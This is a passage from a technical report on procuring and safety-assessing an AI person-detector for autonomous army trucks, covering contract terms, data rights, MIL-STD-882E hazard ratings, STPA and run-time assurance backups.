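For the truck, that argument applies to retraining and technical support but not to the detector, which must work when the truck has no connection. The army should buy each version of the detector as a product, a fixed set of weights that it installs and controls, and buy the retraining as a service.

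Either way, the license can cost more than expected. The Army plans to use AI to improve targeting on the XM-30, a combat vehicle with a minimal crew. Officials received proposals with license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total, on top of the cost of the vehicles. They rejected that pricing and are looking for a cheaper arrangement. At the same rate, licenses for the 40 trucks would cost $12 million a year, or $180 million over 15 years.

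The General Services Administration chose to pay by usage for a chatbot platform because it expected most employees to use the platform little. Paying by usage would be a poor choice for a safety function because it would give units a financial reason to switch the detector off.

### A new contract or an existing one

Using an existing contract is the quickest way to buy. Veterans Affairs leaders told GAO that a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard purchasing rules, can take two years to award. The 2022 guidebook therefore tells program managers to look for a suitable existing contract before creating a new one. Policy also favors products already on the market. The memorandum *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services* (M-26-12) has agencies report why market research and other factors justify any planned non-commercial purchase.

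FEMA chose a quicker way to buy and so lost its chance to require testing. Before the army places an order, it should compare the existing contract with the terms listed below. If it can't add any that are missing, it should use that contract only for things that cannot hurt anyone, such as software for planning truck maintenance.

Defense buyers have a third choice, the other transaction agreement, which is generally exempt from the standard purchasing rules. It is faster, and the two sides can negotiate data rights freely. But it sometimes lacks the usual oversight clauses, so officials have to remember to add them.

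### The terms that later steps depend on

If the army's only contract is with the vehicle maker, that company has to pass each of these terms down to the firm that trains the detector. The last column gives the position under OMB memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025).

| Contract term | What it lets the army do later | Position in M-25-22 |
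|---|---|---|
| Rights to training and test data | Look for gaps in the data; hire another firm to retrain | Contract must settle data and intellectual property rights; the agency decides which it needs |
| Records for each release | Trace a failure to the data and settings behind that version | Agencies are encouraged to obtain documentation |
| Logs | Reconstruct a collision; notice drift | Not listed as a separate term |
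| Notice of model changes | Test a new version before it drives | Agencies should consider requiring notice of new AI features |
| Testing after award | Find out whether performance has fallen | Required |
| Test data the supplier never sees | Measure performance that the supplier could not tune for | Agencies must use data they have defined; the supplier should not have access |
| Incident reporting | Learn of failures before they recur | Not listed as a separate term |
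| Exit and portability | Keep the trucks running if the supplier fails or raises its price | Required |

**Data rights.** Under US defense rules, the army's rights to data depend largely on who paid for it. According to the 2022 guidebook, the government gets unlimited rights in data first produced under the contract, and "government purpose rights" when both sides paid. If the supplier paid for everything, the government may get only limited rights, which let it use the data internally but generally not release it. The army then generally couldn't give the data to a rival firm to retrain the detector, so it would be tied to the original supplier. The contract should give the army full rights to the images its trucks record and the labels it pays for.

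Buying every right is wasteful, however. The Defense Department's *Acquisition and Management of Contractor-Prepared Data* (2025) warns program managers against acquiring everything "just in case" and offers four ways to obtain data later, in order of preference:

- **Priced option.** Bidders name a price for the data while they are still competing, and the army decides later whether to buy. This suits the full training set, which the army may not need until it retrains.
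- **Escrow.** A third party holds the material and releases it after an agreed event, such as the supplier going out of business. The service often carries an annual fee. The supplier should have to deposit new material with each release, or the army could end up with the training set for a detector it no longer uses.
- **Deferred ordering.** The army can order data that the supplier generated under the contract but that nobody had listed as a requirement. The right is limited in scope and time, so the manual generally reserves it for cases where options and escrow do not suit.
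- **Deferred delivery.** The contract names the data, and the supplier delivers it at a later date within a fixed period.

**Release records.** *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) proposes an "AI bill of materials" that would fill the gap in traceability that Lugo and Davis found. It has seven parts: a description of the model and its known weaknesses, a description of the data, the full training history with all settings, a list of components that someone else trained, a list of software libraries, the results of security tests, and the government's rights in each component. The list of components that someone else trained is important because some publicly available models carry licenses that forbid commercial use. This is only a proposal, but the army can require the same seven items in its own contract.

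Under the Defense Department's test manual, testers should work with the program manager on the contract before award. The contract should give them access to the training data, the model's weights, the training settings and the safety documents, in enough detail to check the supplier's own results. The manual separates the test data shared between supplier and testers from an independent set that the supplier never receives. This independent set has no examples in common with the other data sets and includes unfamiliar examples. The manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, so a program buying either must write its own terms.

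The truck should record its camera images, the detector's output, the brake commands and the version number around every hard stop, in a format the army can read without the supplier's software. The supplier should also report serious failures of the same detector in other customers' vehicles, because those vehicles may encounter a rare case first.

**Notice of changes.** In January 2026 the Secretary of War told the department to make suppliers' latest models deployable within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion in procurement. Courtney notes that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize software for their networks. The deadline seems to suit general-purpose models better than software for a truck's brakes. To avoid doubt, the contract should state that no new version goes onto a truck until the army approves it.

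Near the end of the contract, the supplier should hand over the current weights, the army's data and enough knowledge for another firm to take over. The license also has to let the trucks keep using the last accepted version. Otherwise, a safety function could stop working on 40 working vehicles when the contract ends.

### What M-25-22 requires and what it only encourages

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, and to older contracts renewed or extended after that date. Like M-25-21, it exempts national security systems, so the lawyers' ruling on the truck decides whether that exemption applies under both memoranda. M-25-22 also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI. An ordinary delivery van with automatic braking would probably fall under that exclusion, even though its AI can fail dangerously.

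Agencies must test proposed products to the greatest extent practicable when they evaluate proposals. The contract must let them monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter, and the supplier must provide the access and time for this. An agency may let the supplier run the tests instead, but it must then watch the testing closely and ask for results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable. For high-impact uses, the contract must also ensure compliance with the minimum practices in M-25-21.

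For new versions, the memorandum only encourages agencies to require that the version meet performance standards before deployment, or that the supplier restore the old one if it does not. An agency could therefore comply fully and not discover that a new version is worse until its next quarterly test. If the new version missed one person in 50, the trucks would hit about 10 people in those three months, a quarter of the yearly figure calculated earlier, so the army would learn of the problem from collisions before the test. For a safety-critical use, the program office should treat the encouraged terms as compulsory.

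### Lessons that nobody wrote down

The contracts in GAO's sample predate M-25-22, so they aren't evidence of whether the memorandum works. Officials at every agency in the review said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. None of the policies at the four agencies that supplied the 13 cases required staff to record lessons systematically, so each office tends to start from scratch.

Veterans Affairs had several other AI projects on suicide prevention, but its staff did not document what they learned from the one they retired. FEMA officials told their supplier about the trouble with dwelling types but kept no record of that advice. The agency continued with the supplier for another 12 months and had retired the damage model by February 2026.

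The Defense Department promised its buyers standard contract language for AI in June 2022, but the toolkit meant to contain it was still in development in September 2025. GAO recommended that four agencies require staff to collect lessons, including contract clauses that worked, and submit them to a shared government repository. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

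## Analyzing hazards and setting the level of rigor

MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's system safety standard, has a short mandatory part, with definitions and the risk management process, and a long list of optional tasks. If a contract cites the standard without naming any tasks, only the mandatory part binds the supplier and the army gets very little analysis, so the army has to list the analyses it wants by number. The most useful for the truck is Task 208, functional hazard analysis. Engineers go through each of the truck's functions, work out what harm would follow if it failed or worked incorrectly, and use the results to decide how thoroughly to check each piece of software.

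### Rating the missed person

Analysts first rate each hazard's severity. Below "catastrophic" and "critical", the standard has "marginal", which covers injuries causing at least one lost workday and losses of at least $100,000, and "negligible", which covers anything less. A truck that hits someone could kill them, so failing to detect a person is a catastrophic hazard.

Analysts then choose a probability level and read the risk from a matrix:

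| Probability level | Example numbers | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | 0.1 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B, Probable | 0.01 to 0.1 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C, Occasional | 0.001 to 0.01 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D, Remote | 0.000001 to 0.001 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, Improbable | Below 0.000001 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

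Level F, Eliminated, is for hazards that can no longer occur. The numbers come from an optional appendix. A program can use other numbers if it documents them, or verbal descriptions if it has no data. An occasional mishap, for example, is "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item."

At the target miss rate and with no other control, the trucks hit two people a year, or 30 in 15 years. For each of the 40 trucks, that is

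30 / 40 = 0.75

people over its life. By the numbers, the mishap is Frequent. By the verbal descriptions, it is closer to Occasional for a single truck and Probable for the fleet. The disagreement does no harm here, because a mishap that could kill is a high risk at all three levels. The army records High as the truck's initial risk, a baseline that stays fixed while later ratings change.

The choice of exposure period does more damage. The appendix lets analysts count mishaps per item, per hour, per mile or per year, among other units:

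| Exposure | Expected number of people hit | Level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One truck, whole life | 30 / 40 = 0.75 | Frequent | High |
| One truck, one year | 2 / 40 = 0.05 | Probable | High |
| One hour of driving | 2 / 20,000 = 0.0001 | Remote | Serious |
| One encounter | 2 / 40,000 = 0.00005 | Remote | Serious |

The trucks hit two people a year in every row, but an analyst who calculates the probability per hour reports a risk low enough for a less senior official to accept. Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test center, tells its staff in *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026) that a hazard probability is meaningless without a specific exposure period. The army should set the period before anyone calculates a rating. The life of one truck is a sensible choice because it matches the standard's verbal descriptions.

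On that basis, the risk drops to Serious only below 0.001 people hit per truck, a 750-fold reduction. The whole fleet would then be expected to hit fewer than 0.04 people in 15 years, or about a one in 25 chance of hitting anyone.

### Choosing controls in order

The standard ranks controls from most to least effective. For the truck, the ranking might look like this:

1. **Eliminate the hazard.** Use only routes that people cannot enter.
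2. **Change the design to reduce the risk.** Lower the top speed.
3. **Add an engineered safety feature.** Fit an independent radar that stops the truck.
4. **Add a warning device.** Fit a horn or a flashing light.
5. **Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.** Tell soldiers to wear bright vests and keep off the track.

The army should move down the list only when the options above are not feasible or don't reduce the risk enough. For catastrophic and critical hazards, it should avoid relying on the fifth group alone. No amount of training or warning can justify a rating of Eliminated.

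The lower controls depend on people, who make mistakes. Arnold's rules put the probability of human error in safety-critical work between one in 1,000 and one in 10. A hazard analysis there that relies on human action as a major control cannot rate the mishap as less likely than Occasional. Under the same rule, having an operator watch the truck's video feed could not lower the hazard's risk below High in the Defense Department's matrix.

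### Why software has a separate route

Engineers can use the records of thousands of similar valves to estimate how often a brake valve will fail. They rarely have such records for software, because most of it is specific to one application. The standard describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine, and under it analysts cannot rely on severity and probability alone to assess software risk.

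The software criticality index combines the severity of a hazard with a software control category, which describes how much control the software has and whether anything else can intervene. The index runs from 1 for the most critical software to 5 for software that does not affect safety.

| Control category | What the software does | Index if catastrophic | Index if critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can step in to prevent the mishap | 1 | 1 |
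| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but an independent mechanism has time to step in | 1 | 2 |
| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 |
| 4, Influential | Informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 |
| 5, No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 |

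The index sets the level of rigor, meaning the engineering and test tasks required for the software. At index 1, the program analyzes the requirements, architecture, design and code, and does in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 drops the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further. The standard describes each set of tasks in only one sentence, so engineers turn to guides such as the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) for the details.

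A low index number means the program should put more effort into analysis and testing, not that the design is unacceptable. If the tasks are incomplete, the program records the software's contribution to risk as High at index 1, Serious at index 2, Medium at index 3 or Low at index 4. The program manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare the risk for formal acceptance.

The case against failure probabilities is weaker for a learned component, because testers can show the detector thousands of people and count the misses. The measured miss rate holds only for conditions like those tested, so the army needs both to put it into the matrix and to use the rigor tasks to look for problems that the measurement did not cover.

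### How an independent stop changes the ratings

With no backup, the detector belongs in category 1. If it misses someone, nothing else on the truck can prevent the collision, so its index is 1.

If the army adds a radar that can stop the truck by itself, the detector moves to category 2, but the index is still 1 for a mishap that could kill. A single radar probably isn't enough for category 3, which refers to redundant protective mechanisms, in the plural. Category 3 also requires something other than the software to complete the software's command. A truck could meet that second requirement if it drove only while the detector and the separate sensors all reported a clear path.

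The effect on the matrix depends on how often the backup fails to stop the truck for a person the detector has missed:

| Backup | Category | Index | People hit per truck over its life | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | High |
| One radar that fails 1 time in 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.0075 | High |
| One radar that fails 1 time in 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.00075 | Serious |
| Two protections that both fail 1 time in 100,000 | 3 | 2 | 0.0000075 | Serious |

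These failure rates must be measured on the people the detector misses. If a person lying in a ditch is hard for both camera and radar to find, the radar's failure rate averaged over all people will be too low. The radar's software is also safety-critical, because it exists to prevent a death, so it needs its own index.

Another optional appendix suggests rating a software defect by how many independent interlocks remain to prevent a mishap. If the mishap would be catastrophic or critical, the risk is High with no interlocks left, Serious with one and Medium with two. Even the radar that fails one time in 100 counts as an interlock and lowers the risk to Serious, while the matrix still gives High. Because the count doesn't reflect how well an interlock works, the army should not use it to lower a rating based on measured failure rates.

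### Rigor tasks that lose their meaning

At index 1, the supplier has to analyze the code. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) concluded that a program probably could not complete the full set of tasks for a learned function.

One method they mention is modified condition/decision coverage, in which testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose hand-written code applies the brakes if the truck is moving and an obstacle is close. Three tests are enough to exercise this logic: moving with a close obstacle, stationary with a close obstacle, and moving with a distant one.

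A neural network has almost no decisions of this kind, because every image passes through the same arithmetic. Testers could run almost every line of code with one photograph of an empty road and learn nothing about whether the detector recognizes people. Testing every possible input is also infeasible, since even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰.

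Requirements tracing has a similar problem. Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that traditional methods assume a specification that engineers have deduced. The detector has only its training examples. An engineer can trace "stop when the radar reports an obstacle" to particular lines of code, but nobody can trace "detect people lying down" to particular weights. The supplier can still trace that requirement to the training images and tests that include people lying down. This shows whether someone worked on the requirement, but only the test results show whether the detector meets it.

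Other tasks are still useful. Architecture analysis can establish what the detector is allowed to command and what the truck does if the detector stops sending results. Code analysis still works on the hand-written software around the network, which resizes images and passes the detector's boxes to the brake controller. If that software delivered an old camera frame, even a good detector would report on an outdated view of the road.

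### What naval and army safety staff propose

Nagy and Sivapragasam's main proposal is to give the AI less control. They recommend category 3 as the goal for any software that could cause a catastrophic mishap, since it is the safest category such software can reach while it controls dangerous hardware. Moving from index 1 to index 2 also removes the requirement for code analysis, which a network can't satisfy. On the truck, giving the AI less control works only if the other protections are real, because the detector itself misses as many people as before. Index 2 still requires design analysis. In the accompanying slides, *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) ask what design analysis means when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works.

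Second, they propose adding tasks written for AI. These would apply to any function that developers built from approximate data, such as simulations, or from a sample of the cases it will handle. The truck's detector qualifies, but a radar with fixed rules does not. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) describes the 14 tasks that the Navy work had produced by then. They cover five stages: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Each task gives developers questions to answer about the function's safety and reliability.

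The Navy team developed its approach on a hypothetical system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages, and giving a package to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. Using a hypothetical system was a reasonable way to find gaps in the standard, but it cannot show whether the tasks would expose a dangerous detector in a real program.

Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* reports that the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command has begun rewriting its software safety regulation. The office plans to adapt the criteria for severity, software control and level of rigor to AI. One of its concerns is pruning, in which developers remove parts of a trained network to make it smaller. If the supplier prunes the detector to fit the truck's computer, the army needs tests of the pruned version.

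### The revision that has not appeared

The Defense Department has known about these gaps since at least January 2021, when Air Force Materiel Command wrote a draft of revision F. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes the draft, whose cover letter called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking." The draft brought AI into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors, but its AI criticality index was unfinished.

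Later in 2021 the department set up a joint working group to decide whether to revise the standard, replace it with a non-government one or combine the two. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical team had found 62 gaps by October 2024. The Air Force would publish revision F only if the working group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved.

There is no sign that this has happened. The current text is still the 2012 standard with Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Arnold based its May 2026 rules on it. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) explains that Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for programs to identify requirements for reducing it. A few weeks after Change 1 was released, Green said that the standard contained no guidance on AI.

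The army therefore can't obtain AI-specific rigor by citing the standard. It has to write the extra tasks into the contract. The 14 Navy tasks are a good starting point.

### Harm without a failed component

A truck can run someone over even when every component works as intended. Many hazard analyses can miss this kind of accident because they start from a broken part or a software fault and follow the consequences. One lesson Green takes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is that reliable software is not necessarily safe.

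Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe commands instead of broken parts. Mutuel describes four steps, which would work as follows for the truck.

**Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is a person's death. The hazard is that the truck moves toward a person it cannot avoid.

**Drawing the control structure.** The camera sends images to the detector, which sends bounding boxes to the driving computer. The computer commands the brakes and the engine. A remote operator receives alerts from the truck and can stop it.

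**Find the unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways, and each applies to braking:

- The computer does not brake although a person is in the path.
- It brakes on a clear road with another vehicle close behind.
- It brakes too late.
- It releases the brakes too soon.

**The analysis should explain how each hazard could happen.** In the last one, a soldier is standing on the track, and the truck brakes 20 meters away. It takes about 16 meters to stop, which leaves it four meters from the soldier, who then kneels to pick up a dropped radio. The truck's hood blocks the camera's view of the ground for the first five meters, so the kneeling soldier is hidden. The detector correctly reports that the image contains no person. The computer treats the road as clear, releases the brakes and drives forward.

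Nothing has failed, and the truck met its contract requirement to brake before it came within 20 meters. A more accurate detector would not help, because the soldier is not in the image. Analysts can use the scenario to write a new requirement that, after stopping for a person, the truck shall stay still until it has confirmed that the area hidden by the hood is clear. They can also design a track test from it, with a dummy that drops out of view.

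Mutuel reports that STPA revealed missing interfaces in the Army's future helicopter program and produced test cases that covered several disciplines, yet calls it "an avenue but not a complete solution." The method depends heavily on who takes part. A team without drivers and mechanics might never think of someone kneeling in front of a stopped truck. STPA also produces no probabilities, so analysts still have to rate the hazards it finds.

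ISO 21448 is the road-vehicle standard for hazards caused by inadequate performance rather than faults. Developers start by looking for a functional insufficiency, such as the detector's poor performance at detecting people who are lying down, and for the triggering conditions that make it dangerous, such as a mechanic lying beside a parked vehicle at dusk. They can then add training images, lower the speed near parked vehicles or remove the situation from the operating envelope.

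ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design, and they search for unknown ones with varied tests and long trials. Because they can never show that they have found them all, the standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, as *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) notes. MIL-STD-882E defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause harm, although its own process lets officials accept some risk.

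The army should use both methods. ISO 21448 would help analysts find cases where the detector fails to recognize people, and STPA is better suited to finding the case of the kneeling soldier, whom no detector could pick up.

### How far to trust the matrix

The matrix sorts hazards into a few broad categories, which hides some important differences. A truck whose detector misses one person in 50 would hit 15 people over its life, while one whose detector meets the army's target would hit 0.75. Both risks are Frequent and High, so the matrix doesn't show that the first is 20 times worse. Remote covers a thousandfold range of probabilities, so the risk stayed at Serious despite the hundredfold improvement from the second protection.

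The matrix can even put risks in the wrong order. Using the appendix's numbers, consider two hazards that damage only equipment:

- A loss of $9 million with a probability of 0.0009 is Critical and Remote, so the risk is Medium. The expected loss is $8,100.
- A loss of $100,000 with a probability of 0.01 is Marginal and Probable, so the risk is Serious. The expected loss is $1,000.

The army would send the smaller risk to the more senior official.

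Analysts can also lower a rating by splitting a hazard into smaller ones. Suppose a backup reduces the number of people hit to 0.003 per truck, which is still High. If analysts list people who are standing, crouching, lying down and partly hidden as four equal hazards, each comes to 0.00075 and drops to Serious. Braun and colleagues distinguish this event-level view from aggregated risk, the risk of a whole system over time. They argue that designers need aggregated risk in an open environment, where nobody can foresee every event.

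But an aggregate can hide a group of people who bear most of the danger. Braun and colleagues cite Koopman and Widen's term "risk subsidy" for a system that has a good overall risk balance but behaves unacceptably in some conditions. One example is the detector that met its average requirement but missed 40 percent of people lying down. The contract sets a separate limit for each condition to guard against this, and a fleet total guards against splitting.

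New systems make all these problems worse because they have no service record from which to estimate probability. Without data, analysts choose between words such as "unlikely" and "likely to occur sometime," and the choice can change who signs off on the risk.

The matrix can fairly be defended because it is mainly used to sort hazards and send them to the right official, which does not require precise measurement. Under the standard, representative data are preferable to verbal descriptions, programs may adopt a tailored matrix with approval, and a new decision is required when experience shows that a risk was higher than expected. Arnold's rules describe the uneven scale as a deliberate expression of aversion to hazards. Such aversion could justify treating a severe mishap as worse than its expected cost, but it doesn't explain why the $9 million loss gets the lower rating.

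The defense holds for routing decisions, but not when people use the ratings to compare designs or to claim that a truck is safe enough. For those purposes, the army should record the expected number of people hit beside each rating, for the whole fleet and for each condition, with the exposure period and the source of the estimate. An official who sees "Serious" beside "0.03 people over 15 years, assuming the radar fails one time in 1,000" can then question the radar's assumed failure rate.

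## Limiting the harm a wrong output can do

The truck's risk rating fell only when something other than the detector could stop the truck. Run-time assurance is a general method for providing this kind of protection. Engineers place a component they cannot fully verify inside a structure that they can verify. While the system operates, a monitor compares its state or its next command with a verified limit. If the system is about to cross the limit, a simple backup takes over.

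US fighter pilots already fly with such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses Auto GCAS as its main example. The unverified component in that case was the pilot, but the same arrangement works for a neural network because the monitor doesn't depend on how the component arrives at its commands.

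### The parts of the structure

| Part | On the F-16 | On the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | The pilot | The person detector and the driving computer |
| Monitor | Predicts the recovery path and compares it with a terrain map | Measures the distance to any object ahead and compares it with the stopping distance |
| Backup | Rolls to wings level, then pulls up at 5 g | Brakes fully |
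| Decision logic | Starts the recovery and ends it when the path is clear | Applies the brakes and holds them until the area ahead is clear |

Engineers focus verification on the last three parts, which are simple enough for traditional methods. The monitor's logic also stays valid when the supplier changes the detector. Hobbs and colleagues stress, however, that engineers using run-time assurance still need some confidence in the primary controller.

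The F-16's Auto GCAS does not depend on what the pilot sees, because it gets the aircraft's position from its instruments and the shape of the ground from a stored map. No map can show the truck's monitor where people will be standing, so the monitor needs its own sensor. If it used the detector's output instead, it would also miss anyone the detector missed.

### When the backup has to take over

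The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed, because a system can be within every limit and still be certain to break one. A car going 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can't stop it in time.

Let φ(*t*) be the state of the system *t* seconds after the backup takes over. A handover is safe if

- φ(*t*) stays within the limits for every *t* from 0 to *T*, and
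- φ(*T*) is a state that the backup can hold indefinitely.

For the truck, the final state is a standstill. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup might end in level flight or a circle. With a person at distance *d*, the truck's condition becomes

*d* > *v* *t*ᵣ + *v*² / (2*a*),

where *v* is the speed, *t*ᵣ the response time and *a* the deceleration. At 30 kilometers an hour on wet gravel, the right-hand side is the 16 meters calculated earlier. The contract lets the detector wait until the person is 20 meters away. The backup therefore has to step in somewhere in the four meters between, which the truck covers in about half a second. Any earlier, it overrides a detector that is still on time. Any later, the truck cannot stop.

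At 40 kilometers an hour the truck needs 26 meters to stop, so the gap disappears. The gap also disappears at 30 kilometers an hour if mud cuts the deceleration from 3 to 2 meters per second squared, because the truck then needs 21.5 meters. The monitor should therefore use the truck's actual speed and a cautious estimate of its braking. If someone steps out 10 meters ahead, only a lower speed helps. At 15 kilometers an hour the truck stops in 5 meters.

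The decision logic also needs a rule for when the backup gives up control. A "latched" design keeps the backup in control until the system meets a separate release condition. The truck needs a latched design because it could otherwise stop, start again, and hit the soldier who has knelt in front of it.

### ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM International published F3269, the aviation standard for run-time assurance, in 2017. The first edition was for unmanned aircraft. The standard describes a design that combines a "complex function", such as a learned controller, with a safety monitor and one or more recovery functions that always respond to the same input in the same way. The 2021 edition's title covers aircraft in general, and that edition allows designs that adjust a command instead of replacing it.

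Recovery functions can conflict. An aircraft might be about to hit the ground and enter a no-fly zone at once. One experimental design handles the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, even if the aircraft then enters the zone. The truck's designers face a similar choice when a person is ahead and another vehicle is close behind. They should rank the person first and use a longer following distance to protect the vehicle.

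F3269 does not apply to trucks, but the army can write the same architecture into its contract.

### What the X-62A flights showed

The X-62A is an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. In Air Combat Evolution, a program run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, a learned agent controlled the aircraft on multiple sorties against simulated adversaries, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). These flights are good evidence that a learned agent can fly a real fighter, but weaker evidence that it can use one in combat because, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the aircraft does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions beyond air-to-air combat.

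Researchers have also used the same aircraft to test Guardrails, a protective structure that enforces limits on g-forces, altitude and where the aircraft may fly. Far from a limit, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the aircraft approaches one, Guardrails blends in more of a backup maneuver, giving it full control if necessary. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports five flights with 14 test scenarios. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and the aircraft stayed within them every time.

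But a human rather than a learned agent flew the aircraft in those tests. Fourteen successes are also too few to establish a failure rate as low as one in 1,000. And instruments can measure altitude and g-forces directly, whereas the truck's monitor has to detect a person in dust and tall grass.

Other researchers have combined a learned controller with run-time assurance in simulation. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flew a model of the X-62A toward another aircraft, and the run-time assurance software had to steer it away. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) analyzed the hazards of a planned flight test with a neural network as wingman. The plan included a safety pilot ready to take over at any time, fixed altitude limits, no adversaries, and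 a simulation of every scenario before flight. Each of these precautions is itself a control, so a buyer who later removes the safety pilot cannot rely on results obtained with one on board.

### The Defense Department's precepts

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) applies similar ideas to unmanned vehicles of every kind. Its 36 precepts are recommendations, but a program that departs from one should document why, and the risk acceptance authority should approve any added risk.

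A "deterministic checkpoint", a term coined in the guide, is a point at which a person or verified software reviews what the autonomous software plans to do and can block it. Where nobody can supervise closely enough, checkpoints should limit how long a function runs, where it operates and how much it can influence the vehicle's movement. For example, they could keep the truck within the speed limit and on its approved route. The guide cites F3269 as an example of this approach.

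Safety software should also be physically and functionally separate from everything else. In one of the guide's examples, a ground vehicle checks its stability on a different processor from the one it uses to navigate. The truck's backup should have its own processor, power supply and connection to the brakes.

Separate electronics can still fail together through a common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several protections at once. The guide tells designers to minimize common-cause failures that create high or serious risks, and gives the example of a steering actuator with redundant position sensing. A duplicate camera would protect the truck against a broken lens but not against dust, so the army should ask for sensors that work on different physical principles.

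If something fails, the vehicle should move to a preset safe state. The guide describes an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat went into its preset state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. Another example is a ground vehicle that loses its radio link and keeps rolling down a slope into people. An instruction to stop is therefore not enough for the truck, which also needs brakes that hold on a hill without power or a radio signal.

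The guide suggests handling unfamiliar inputs by setting confidence boundaries for a model, rejecting any prediction outside them and passing the decision to a person. This catches only some errors. The National Academies committee explains that a network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may not register a new object that differs in some other way. A soldier carrying brushwood could look like a bush, and the detector might give that wrong answer a high confidence score. When an object gets an uncertain score, the committee recommends hedging by slowing down, moving closer and turning up the headlights.

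### How much a proximity stop helps the truck

Suppose the supplier fits a laser scanner that stops the truck for anything solid in its path. It catches 99 percent of the people whom the detector misses. The expected number of people hit each year falls from two to

2 × 0.01 = 0.02,

or one every 50 years.

This assumes that the scanner's failures have nothing to do with the detector's. Dust scatters laser light and also hides people from a camera. If 5 percent of the detector's misses occur in dust that blinds both sensors, the figure becomes

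2 × (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.12.

That is six times as many people, 1.8 over 15 years instead of 0.3. Testing the scanner in clear air would not reveal the difference.

| Design | People hit per year |
|---|---|
| Detector alone | 2 |
| Scanner that catches 99%, failures independent | 0.02 |
| Same scanner, with 5% of misses in blinding dust | 0.12 |
| Scanner that catches 99.9%, same dust | 0.10 |
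| The 99% scanner plus a dust sensor that parks the truck in 90% of blinding dust | 0.03 |

A scanner that is ten times better in clear air hardly changes the result, because most of the remaining strikes happen in dust. A fairly ordinary sensor that works in dust prevents three-quarters of them. Radar would probably work better than a laser, because its longer waves pass through dust more easily. The army would then have to look for other conditions in which both the radar and the camera fail.

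The catch rate also applies only to the pair of sensors it was measured on. If a retrained detector misses fewer people standing up and more people lying down, the scanner may catch a smaller share of the misses, even though the scanner itself hasn't changed. The army can keep its verification of the scanner's logic but has to measure the catch rate again.

### What false stops cost

A scanner that stops for anything solid will also stop for tall grass. If it does so once every 10 hours, the fleet makes

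20,000 / 10 = 2,000

false stops a year, ten times as many as the contract allows. If one in 1,000 of them ends with the vehicle behind running into the truck, the army has two such collisions a year. Anyone who wants to halt a convoy could also do it with a cardboard box.

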